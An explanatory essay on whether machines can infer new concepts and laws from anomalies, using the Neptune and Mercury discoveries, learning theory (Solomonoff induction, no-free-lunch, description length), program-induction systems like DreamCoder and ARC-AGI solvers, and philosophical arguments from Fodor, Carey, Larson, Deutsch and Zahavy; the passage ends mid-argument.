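# Strong AI and the inference of new concepts and laws from unexpected situations

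## What inferring a new law from a surprise involves

Strong AI is a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. The usual contrast is with weak or narrow AI, programs that do set tasks well, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers have long distinguished the two by the human ability to draw a new concept or general law from something unexpected. A concept is a category or quantity used to describe observations, such as "mass" or "gene". A law is a general statement that relates concepts and holds for cases nobody has observed yet. An anomaly is an observation that contradicts what the observer's current model predicts.

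Two anomalies in nineteenth-century astronomy show what the ability involves. They looked alike, and the same astronomer gave both the same kind of explanation, but he was right about only one.

### Neptune and Mercury

William Herschel discovered the planet Uranus in 1781. Earlier observers had seen it but taken it for a star; Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, counts 17 such sightings. Together with the newer observations, these sightings covered much of the planet's 84-year orbit. But when the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard compiled tables of its motion in 1821, no single orbit fitted both the old sightings and the new ones, even after he had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. The misfit shrank during the 1820s, nearly vanished around 1830, and by the 1840s was larger than ever, at between 50 and 100 arcseconds, or at most about a twentieth of the width of the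 full Moon.

Bouvard blamed the old observations until new ones also departed from his tables. A single comet strike around 1781 would not explain an error that kept changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive moon fitted the data, which covered more than a century. The two remaining explanations were that Newton's law of gravitation did not hold exactly so far from the Sun, or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

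Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, never doubted Newton's law of gravity. He assumed a starting value for the unseen planet's distance, then looked for the orbit and mass that best fit the observed positions of Uranus. His letter reached the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Johann Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. They found an object missing from the chart, about one degree from the position Le Verrier had predicted. By the next night it had moved, which confirmed that it was the planet, now called Neptune.

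In 1859 Le Verrier reported a misfit in the orbit of Mercury. A planet moves in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse nearest the Sun, the perihelion, creeps slowly round. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, set out the account in modern figures. Observers on Earth see an advance of 5,599.7 arcseconds a century. A slow wobble of the Earth's own axis accounts for 5,025.6 of them and the pull of the other planets for about 531.5. Some 43 are left over. (Le Verrier's own figure was 38; the later figure of 42.95 is Simon Newcomb's from 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*.)

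Le Verrier tried the kind of explanation that had worked before and proposed a planet or a belt of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing such a planet pass in front of the Sun, and it was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan at eclipses until 1908, but it does not exist.

Others tried changing the law. In Newton's theory, the force between two masses M and m at a distance r is GMm/r², where G is a constant. With an exponent of exactly 2, a lone planet's ellipse keeps the same orientation. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that a slightly larger exponent makes the ellipse rotate. If the exponent is 2 + δ, the perihelion advances by about πδ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so a δ of 0.00000016 gives the missing 43 arcseconds. Berche and Medina note that the same exponent spoiled the results for the other planets.

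Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity of 1915 provided the explanation that lasted. It describes gravitation as a curvature of space and time instead of a force acting across a distance. It predicts that the perihelion advances by 6πGM/(c²p) radians per orbit, where M is now the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light and p is a length fixed by the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury that comes to 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein's formula has no adjustable number, whereas Hall adjusted one number to match one observation, so his fit was weak evidence on its own.

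### Five steps

What the astronomers did breaks down into five steps:

1. They noticed an anomaly. They could do so only because they had a model exact enough to be measurably wrong.
2. They decided what mattered. Le Verrier kept the old sightings that Bouvard had distrusted, and subtracted the known effects of Jupiter and Saturn before looking at what remained.
3. They formed a hypothesis, with a new concept where the old ones would not do.
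4. They tested it against its rivals.
5. They applied it to new cases.

This five-step division is a convenient way to compare very different kinds of evidence, from game scores to laboratory results, and is not based on a theory of the scientific mind. *Towards Strong AI* (Eschker and Liu, 2024), which also takes Neptune as its main example, uses three steps: creating a new model, exploring it, and comparing its predictions with what people observe. Each of the five steps can fail separately, so the finer division makes it possible to identify where a failure occurred.

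James Challis, in Cambridge, failed at the first step, noticing the anomaly. During his own search, he recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August 1846, weeks before astronomers in Berlin identified it. He compared the two nights' lists as far as the 39th star, then stopped because he was satisfied that his method worked. Neptune was number 49, so he missed it.

The fifth step refuted a more promising idea, the Titius–Bode rule, which places the planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Le Verrier had used the rule to fix his starting distance. It had earned some trust because it fitted the known planets, then Uranus, discovered after its publication, at n = 6, and the asteroids, which filled a gap at n = 3. For the next planet the rule gives 38.8, but Neptune lies at 30.1.

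Le Verrier's hypothetical planet differed from Neptune in ways that the telescope in Berlin could not show. He calculated an orbit of 217 years, but Neptune's takes 165. Krajnović explains that the calculated orbit had to run close to the real one during the years when Neptune was disturbing Uranus most, or it would not have explained the data. The Harvard astronomer Benjamin Peirce was therefore too harsh when he called the discovery a happy accident. Still, a correct prediction came from a substantially false hypothesis, which is a good reason to keep the fourth and fifth steps separate.

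The steps do not always come in order. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso worked out what a draft of the new theory implied for Mercury, and found 18 arcseconds instead of 43. According to Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on working on the draft for two more years. They consider this perfectly rational, because the theory fell short but no observation flatly contradicted it. The Mercury anomaly came in late, as a test, and had not prompted Einstein's work. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, traces the theory's origin to a conflict between Newton's action at a distance and the field theory of electromagnetism, at a time when almost no observations counted against Newton.

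### Three degrees of novelty

The three explanations differ in how much they changed. Neptune required only new values in a known law, the mass and orbit of one more planet. Hall's exponent gave a new law but kept the existing concepts of mass, distance and force. General relativity needed a new concept, because no rewriting of the formula can express it in terms of Newtonian forces.

Mathematicians already knew about curved geometry when Einstein learned it with the help of a friend, Marcel Grossmann. Einstein's new idea was to treat curvature as a physical quantity that matter produces and that affects how planets move. Requiring a machine to build its concepts from nothing would therefore be asking for something that Einstein did not do either.

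The degrees also overlap. Berche and Medina compare dark matter to an extra planet and dark energy to a change in the law of gravitation. Dark matter is unseen mass that cosmologists infer from the motions of visible matter. If it turns out to consist of an unknown kind of particle, it will be both a hidden body and a new concept.

The astronomers' position was hard because the data available at the time did not show whether to change Newton's law or keep it and add an unseen planet. Adding a planet was right in 1846 but wrong in 1859. A test that tells the machine which kind of answer to look for removes much of this difficulty.

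### Strong AI and artificial general intelligence

Eschker and Liu include discovery in their definition of strong AI, which they envision as having general cognitive abilities and scientific creativity comparable to people's. The philosopher John Searle used the term for a different claim, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. That claim is about consciousness and understanding rather than ability, and can be set aside here.

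Strong AI is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its definitions differ. Some people mean a system that can automate most economically valuable work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea comes from the researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains why it measures efficiency instead of skill: a developer with unlimited training data can get a system to any level of skill, which hides how well the system generalises.

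The two definitions differ in how closely they relate to inferring laws from surprises. A machine could automate most paid work without ever inferring a new law, since most paid work does not require one. Chollet's definition comes closer, because a surprise is by nature something with few examples, though learning a skill quickly is still different from finding a law that nobody knows.

Coping with unexpected circumstances was once on the list of "AI-complete" problems, those so hard that solving one would take general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules written by specialists, had shown why this problem belonged on the list. They worked in situations the specialists had foreseen and broke down in others. The list as a whole is now dated, since it also included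 machine translation, which language models now do routinely.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians sort reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form, and Zahavy lays out his scheme in terms of a rule, a case and a result. For example, the rule might be that a massive planet beyond Uranus would pull Uranus off its calculated path. Deduction goes from the rule and the case (there is such a planet) to the result (Uranus strays), and the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule, as when someone sees planet after planet disturb its neighbours and concludes that planets always do. Abduction goes from the rule and the result back to the case. Uranus strays, and an outer planet would explain it, so perhaps there is one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026),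 a survey of abduction in language models, reports Peirce as saying that deduction proves that something must be, induction shows that something actually is, and abduction suggests that it may be.

Neptune fits this pattern, but general relativity does not, because Einstein had no rule to reason back from and had to make one. Zahavy allows for this by letting abduction produce "a new Rule" as well as a case, but that gives two achievements of very different size the same name. Peirce also used the word in two ways, sometimes for forming an explanatory hypothesis and sometimes for choosing one. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection. Philosophers today mostly use the word for inference to the best explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone hears that Tim and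 Harry, who had fallen out, have just been jogging together, and concludes that they are friends again. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, points out that Peirce never mentions a *best* explanation in his writings on abduction.

If an experiment gives a model a list of explanations, a high score shows only that the model can select among them. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) describes a stricter test, which uses fictional worlds so that the model cannot simply remember the answer. The experimenters hide a statement, for instance that all rats are mammals, and the model has to propose it as the explanation of what it has read. The models of the time generated these explanations with high accuracy when the tree of categories was shallow and one hypothesis was enough. But they only had to supply a missing relation between existing concepts, such as "rat" and "mammal".

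In a 1952 letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew a sketch of discovery with experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Statements follow from the axioms by deduction, and scientists test them against experience. No logical path leads from experience up to the axioms, so reaching them takes an intuitive jump. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for the jump. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), which reproduces the sketch, describes this limit as debated, now that systems such as Co-Scientist have generated hypotheses and laboratories have confirmed some of the predictions. A confirmed prediction is evidence for the third and fourth steps, but it doesn't show whether the hypothesis contained a new concept or combined known ones in a new way.

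### How current systems learn

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models. These are neural networks, very long chains of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

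Pretraining minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is called surprisal, so in a narrow sense pretraining consists entirely of surprises. But each one changes the weights only slightly, and the procedure never requires the network to stop, state a hypothesis and check it. Something that works like a law may still form in the weights, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

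Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a problem many times, something grades the attempts (such as a program that checks answers or a second model that imitates people's preferences), and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. Because the method needs only a grade, a model can find solutions that are in no text it has read. A machine can grade a computer program or a formal proof within minutes or hours, but testing a hypothesis in physics may take decades. Astronomers took 49 years to give up on Vulcan.

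After training, the developer normally fixes the model's weights. The model then adapts only through in-context learning, in which the information in its current input affects its output. If a user describes an invented rule and gives a few examples, the model can often apply the rule to a new case, but it does not retain the rule once that information is removed from the input. Continual learning, in which a system continues to learn from experience after release and retains what it learns, would remove this limit.

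In practice, a model runs inside a harness, which is software that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and selects which notes and earlier results go back into its input. The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. At its highest effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. An inferred law may therefore be stored in the model's weights, in its current input or in a file that the harness keeps, and the network itself has learned something lasting only if the law is in the weights.

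The question is then how far a machine can get through all five steps, and at which degree of novelty, when nobody has told it that there is anything to find. For most of the history of AI, research had not delivered this, but by December 2026 it partly had. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of written rules, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. In both cases people had done some of the early work. Designers had built the games so that players could discover the rules, and Bernhard Riemann had posed his problem in 1859. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the harder test of training a model only on what physicists knew before general relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory.

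## What learning theory says about finding laws from few observations

Le Verrier could either add a planet or doubt Newton's law because both options fitted what astronomers had seen of Uranus. More generally, any finite set of observations fits infinitely many laws, which lead to different predictions. Learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies when a learner can still predict well and how many observations that takes.

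### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman made up the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before some future date t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald on record is then grue as well as green, so the record supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the first one newly examined after t will be blue, not green.

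The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains why grue can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose a language's basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before t and otherwise green. Its speakers need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. The two languages are symmetrical, and nothing in their grammar or meaning gives a reason to prefer ours.

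Goodman answered that people prefer words with a longer record of use in predictions, and he called such words better entrenched. This describes what people do, but it is hard to apply to new concepts, which have no record. Goodman did let a word inherit some entrenchment from an older word it derives from.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists have a more quantitative version of the problem, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A learner has to predict whether a bowl is tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright and whether it reeks. Three bits make eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty. Four possibilities remain for the other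 two:

| The two untried bowls | Errors if the learner guesses "not tasty" for both | Errors if it guesses "not tasty" for the first and "tasty" for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 1 |

Either way, the learner gets four of eight guesses wrong, an average error rate of 50%. Any other way of guessing gives the same average, so continuing the pattern works no better than breaking it. The same holds for any number of features and any incomplete set of examples. Wolpert concluded that, on average, all learning algorithms are equivalent.

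Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving each possibility equal weight in the average. Equal weights amount to assuming that the bowls already tried carry no information about the rest, which makes learning impossible from the start. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert must justify equal ones. They still accept a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that every rule for making predictions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to select some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

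Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a bias towards simplicity suits the world as it is. Random data almost never compress much. At most one random bit string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself, while real data sets usually compress far more than that. Neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and even untrained networks with random weights gave higher probability to simple continuations. This helps explain why one kind of network can learn so many different tasks, but it doesn't settle what counts as simple, which was the problem with green and grue.

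### Solomonoff's answer

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program. His method uses every program whose output begins with the data so far, where programs are strings of bits in a chosen general-purpose language. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin n times. The prediction is a weighted vote of these programs.

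Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a 10-bit program prints "green" for ever, and a 15-bit program prints "green" until date t and "blue" afterwards. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of green. If no other program fitted, the first emerald after t would be green with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If it were blue, the 10-bit program would no longer fit the data and would be ruled out, leaving all the weight on the 15-bit program, which had been a candidate from the start. This is a very simple model of learning from a surprise.

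Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains what mathematicians have proved about this kind of prediction. If the data come from any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. Each prediction can also be scored by its surprisal in bits (−log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome). However long the sequence runs, the total surprisal exceeds that of any competing program by at most that program's length in bits.

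The proof starts from the probability that the weighted vote assigns to the whole sequence. This probability is a sum over all programs, so it is at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that any one n-bit program assigns. Taking logarithms turns the factor 2⁻ⁿ into an excess of at most n bits.

If a law has no randomness, a program that encodes it predicts every bit with certainty, so the program's total surprisal is zero. If the program is 15 bits long, the weighted vote can therefore accumulate at most 15 bits of surprisal. Each time the vote gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, its surprisal grows by at least one bit, so it can make this mistake at most 15 times. This limit depends on the program's length, not on how many other programs are in the vote.

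No computer can carry out the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963, against a related project of Rudolf Carnap's. Suppose a program could learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. A second program could then run this predictor and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor would never learn the resulting sequence, even though a computer generated it, so no such predictor can exist.

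A computer can approximate Solomonoff's weights by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but Sterkenburg points out that someone has to decide when to stop. If a computable procedure makes that decision, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that approximations give up universal convergence, which was the method's main attraction.

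The method also depends on the programming language. In a language with built-in commands for grue and bleen, the short program would print "grue" and the long one would have to define green, so the odds would be 32 to 1 in favor of grue. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other using a translator of fixed length, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most a constant. With enough data the constant stops mattering, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible language.

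With few data, the constant can determine which hypothesis is preferred, because a translator may take hundreds of bits, while the green and grue hypotheses in the example differ by only five. An unexpected situation usually provides few observations, so the long-run guarantee is of little help where strong AI would need it.

Advocates such as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider Solomonoff's theory a well-founded account of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg doubts that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The convergence proof requires only that every candidate has a weight above zero, and many weightings unrelated to simplicity meet that condition. Giving short programs more weight leads to fewer mistakes if the true law is short in the chosen language. Whether it is short depends on the world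 and the language, and cannot be determined from the mathematics alone.

### Minimum description length

Minimum description length is the practical version of Solomonoff's idea. It compares hypotheses that a computer can handle, instead of combining the predictions of all possible programs. It picks the one that minimizes the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data with its help.

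Listing 1,000 yes-or-no observations one by one takes 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 100 bits to state and is right 95% of the time needs about 286 more bits to record its errors, or 386 in total. A more elaborate rule that is always right takes 500 bits to state, so the simple rule gives a shorter description despite its errors. With 10,000 observations and the same error rate, the simple rule needs about 2,964 bits and the elaborate one still needs 500. The two totals are equal at about 1,400 observations. Below that number it is reasonable to tolerate the anomalies, and above it recording them takes more bits than a better law would add.

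Asaph Hall's modified law of gravity shows the trade-off, because the bits needed to write down his exponent cancel part of what the law saves on Mercury. General relativity doesn't need those bits, but it can't be stated briefly in a language that has only masses, distances and forces. A learner confined to that language could well do better, by this measure, to keep Newton's law and record Mercury as an exception, because it lacks a language in which the better law is short.

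Pretraining a language model minimizes average surprisal, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains is the number of bits per token needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. This quantity excludes the bits needed to write down the model itself. When Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of standard data sets, they counted the bits for both the encoded labels and the compressed weights. The total was usually still well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly.

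### How a program can gain a concept

Program induction means searching for a program that reproduces the observed data. The simplest method is to try every candidate, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. A language with 20 primitives (built-in commands) has 20⁶, or 64 million, six-step programs. If the same four steps keep appearing together in solutions to different problems, the learner can store them as a 21st primitive, which shortens a six-step program containing them to three steps. There are only 21³, or 9,261, three-step programs, almost 7,000 times fewer.

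The stored piece of code works as a concept, and description length is a test of whether it is worth having. Picking one of 20 primitives takes about 4.3 bits, so the six-step program takes about 26 bits and the three-step version about 13. Storing the four-step definition takes about 17 bits once, and using it saves about 13 bits per case, so the concept shortens the total description only if it is used in at least two cases. This is a good reason for the last of the five steps, applying a hypothesis to new cases.

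Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that gains concepts in this way. It learns in cycles:

- **Waking:** it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, each of which usually consists of a few examples.
- **Abstraction:** it rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms to expose code that they share, and stores the pieces that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions.
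- **Dreaming:** it trains a neural network on earlier solutions and on problems made from random combinations of stored code, so that the network can suggest which primitives to try first.

Stored code makes the programs shorter, and the network reduces the number of options worth trying at each step.

DreamCoder's way of sorting a list shows how concepts build on each other. It first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then to find the nth largest, and finally sorted the list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The resulting program makes five calls to stored functions, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. On a set of 108 text-editing problems with a ten-minute limit,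 learning raised the share DreamCoder solved from 3.7% to 79.6%.

DreamCoder also rediscovered physical laws, as the program BACON had done in the 1970s by searching through combinations of measured quantities. Ellis and colleagues took 60 laws and mathematical identities from crib sheets for physics exams and generated numbers that obeyed each one. The system started with arithmetic and a few general operations on lists. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the equations. It first built the basics of vector algebra, then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

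This is evidence that a machine can form a concept and use it to find a law. But the experimenters had already done the first two steps, since each task contained numbers from a single equation in quantities that physicists had chosen. Physicists also already knew the inverse-square pattern that DreamCoder learned. The pattern can be written in the original primitives, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued on similar grounds that learning never produces a truly new concept. Still, learned concepts made a practical difference in the sorting example, where the search took ten minutes with them and would have taken 10⁷² years without them.

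The first concepts are the hardest to find because the learner has no earlier ones to build on. When Ellis and colleagues started DreamCoder with little more than the core of the 1959 programming language Lisp, it needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 exercises of the kind found in introductory programming courses. It succeeded because some tasks were easy enough to solve first and their solutions contained pieces that were useful for the others. A learner with a single unexplained observation in an unfamiliar field has no such easier tasks to start with.

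### Program induction in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work uses the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test the ability to find a rule from very few examples. In ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule. People spend a median of 2.3 minutes on each attempt.

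This has not been easy with general-purpose programming languages. Trelis' *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that two people spent about three months on systems that write Python programs for ARC-AGI-2, and finally scored 1.67% on the semi-private puzzles. A purpose-built language does not guarantee success either. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver that has its own language for objects in grids and uses neural guidance to search for programs. It outperformed brute force by a factor of 235, but solved only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles in the older and easier ARC-AGI-1.

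AlexNot did better without any neural network. It uses an evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, which applies the idea of description length quite directly (Case and Danger, 2026, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Built-in pattern detectors steer the search towards likely candidates. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger put this on a par with the top three contest entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, but the comparison is loose because those entries earned their scores on private puzzles. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. A variant, AlexNot-ODE, recovers known differential equations from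 sparse and noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business.

The low cost is the most interesting result because it shows how much searching a suitable bias can save. But people supplied that bias. ARC-AGI uses only rules built from notions that nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting, and Case and Danger based AlexNot's detectors on the same notions. Nobody can prepare a machine this way for a law whose concepts are still unknown.

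Large language models get their bias from training, which makes it broader but harder to examine. They can write programs in ordinary programming languages, and agents such as GPT-6 Astra now write down the rules of games they play. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes these written rules as symbolic world models. When such a model finds a rule from a few examples, it may have inferred the rule or met something like it before. Webb and Ramapuram (2026) built a small program-writing system, Cadmus, for experiments in which this difference matters. They showed that GPT-5 brings unknown prior assumptions to the same tasks, so it is unsuitable for studies that require a full understanding of how the training data relate to the task. Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PBEBench*, try to separate reasoning from subject knowledge by using a test modelled on historical linguistics,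 where scholars infer the regular sound changes that turned one language into another.

In principle, then, a machine can infer a law from few observations. If the law has no randomness and takes 100 bits to state, Solomonoff's ideal predictor will assign the actual next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. A practical learner needs either a language in which the law is much shorter or good guidance about where to search. Both are forms of inductive bias, and nobody yet knows the right bias for a law unlike any that people have found before.

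## Arguments that machines cannot form new concepts, and the replies

Jerry Fodor's argument that learning never produces a truly new concept applies to every learner, human or machine. Other critics think people can form new concepts but computers, or at least today's language models, cannot. A group of cognitive scientists has offered a mathematical proof that machine learning will not produce anything like a human mind.

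### Fodor's argument and children's counting

Suppose an experimenter rewards someone for picking out grue objects. The subject guesses that green objects are the right ones, and after date t the guess begins to fail. Eventually the subject tries a rule that switches from green to blue at t, and makes no more mistakes. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor drew a surprising conclusion from cases like this:

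1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about which things it covers and testing the hypothesis on examples.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only if it can already represent what the hypothesis is about.
3. Anyone who learns the concept "grue" could therefore represent grue things beforehand.
4. So learning never extends the range of what a learner can think.

A learner can build the concept "grue" from simpler concepts, but the simplest concepts have no parts to build them from. Fodor concluded that these are innate, or that they enter the mind by some process other than learning. He also thought that most concepts named by a single word have no parts, which seemed to commit him to saying that the concept of a carburettor is innate.

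Fodor's argument was about people, and none of its premises is specific to machines. If he was right, Einstein could already represent curved spacetime before he thought of it, so general relativity is not an example of a human ability that machines lack. A general-purpose programming language can express any concept that a computer program can apply, so a computer can express every concept available to a mind that works by computation. For the argument to apply only to machines, someone would have to show that people acquire their basic concepts in some way other than learning, and that machines cannot acquire them that way.

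Being able to express a concept is also different from having built it. Engineers can make every circuit in a computer out of one kind of logic gate, called NAND, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. In Fodor's sense, a box of NAND gates can already express a chess program, but somebody still has to find the right arrangement among an enormous number of possible ones. Discovery depends on what a search can reach, and DreamCoder's stored code greatly increased that, even though it added nothing to what its language could express.

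The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's conclusion itself. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she argues that children do extend the range of what they can think, by a process she calls bootstrapping. Her main example is counting. Small children can track up to three or four objects exactly and estimate larger quantities, but neither ability gives them the concept of exactly seven. They learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a list with almost no meaning. Then they learn what "one" means, months later "two", and then "three". Usually between three and four years old, they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object to the set. After that they can use all the number words they know. The words in the list served as placeholders, and the analogy between the list and the sets gave them their meaning.

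Fodor and others replied that noticing the analogy is itself forming a hypothesis, so the child must already be able to represent "one more". In 2006, Lance Rips and colleagues objected instead that the child's evidence fits other number systems equally well, such as one that returns to the beginning after some number the child has not reached. This is Goodman's problem of green and grue again, and Carey's account needs some inductive bias to avoid it.

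A program can go through much the same stages. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman described a program that receives number words paired with sets of objects and searches for a short rule that predicts the word. It learns "one", "two" and "three" in order, then switches to a recursive rule that covers the whole list. Recursion was one of its built-in operations, so Fodor could object that the program could already express everything it learned, but he would have to say the same about the child.

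### Larson and Deutsch on missing theories

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning (deduction, induction and abduction) reduces to the others. Rule-based programs use deduction and machine learning uses induction, but Larson argues that general intelligence also needs abduction, even to follow an ordinary conversation, and that nobody knows how to program it. He concludes that no known line of research leads to general intelligence. He calls the belief that it is inevitable a myth, but does not say that it is impossible.

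Larson's argument is weakest where it moves from how a system learns to what it can do afterwards. Training a network to predict text is induction, but the text is full of people explaining things, and the network might get better at predicting it by developing a procedure for generating explanations. One of Larson's own examples, the Winograd schema, now counts against his argument. These are sentences such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Language models now answer nearly all of them correctly, so either the models perform the everyday abduction Larson had in mind or the sentences never required it. His claim about scientific discovery is harder to test and has held up longer.

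David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, agrees that something is missing but is certain that a computer could have it. Known physics implies that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, given enough time and memory, and a brain is a physical object. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by deriving them from observations. Deutsch argues that nobody has explained how people come up with good guesses, and that until someone does, nobody will be able to write a program that comes up with them.

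Evolution is a counterexample, since it produced human creativity without any theory. Training a network is similar, because engineers specify a measure of success but do not write the resulting procedure. Deutsch was unimpressed by the artificial evolution of his day because he suspected that when a simulated robot "evolved" a way to walk, most of the knowledge had come from the programmer who set up the problem. The same suspicion is reasonable whenever people choose the question, the variables and the test for an AI system.

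Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details ruins it. By this standard, Hall's adjustable exponent was a poor explanation of Mercury's orbit, and general relativity is a good one. If a machine produced a good new explanation without a person supplying the main idea, that would count against Deutsch's view that the theory of creativity must come first. In Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could say why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it, and Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

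### General relativity and the jump to new axioms

Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and has a narrower target, the large language model. His argument runs as follows:

1. Induction needs observations that the current theory gets wrong, and around 1907 Newton's theory of gravity got almost none wrong.
2. Deduction needs premises, and Einstein's crucial idea was itself a premise.
3. Einstein reached it by abduction, and he did so by imagining what a falling or accelerating observer would feel.
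4. A language model has only words about falling and no sensations to imagine with.
5. A language model therefore cannot make such a jump.

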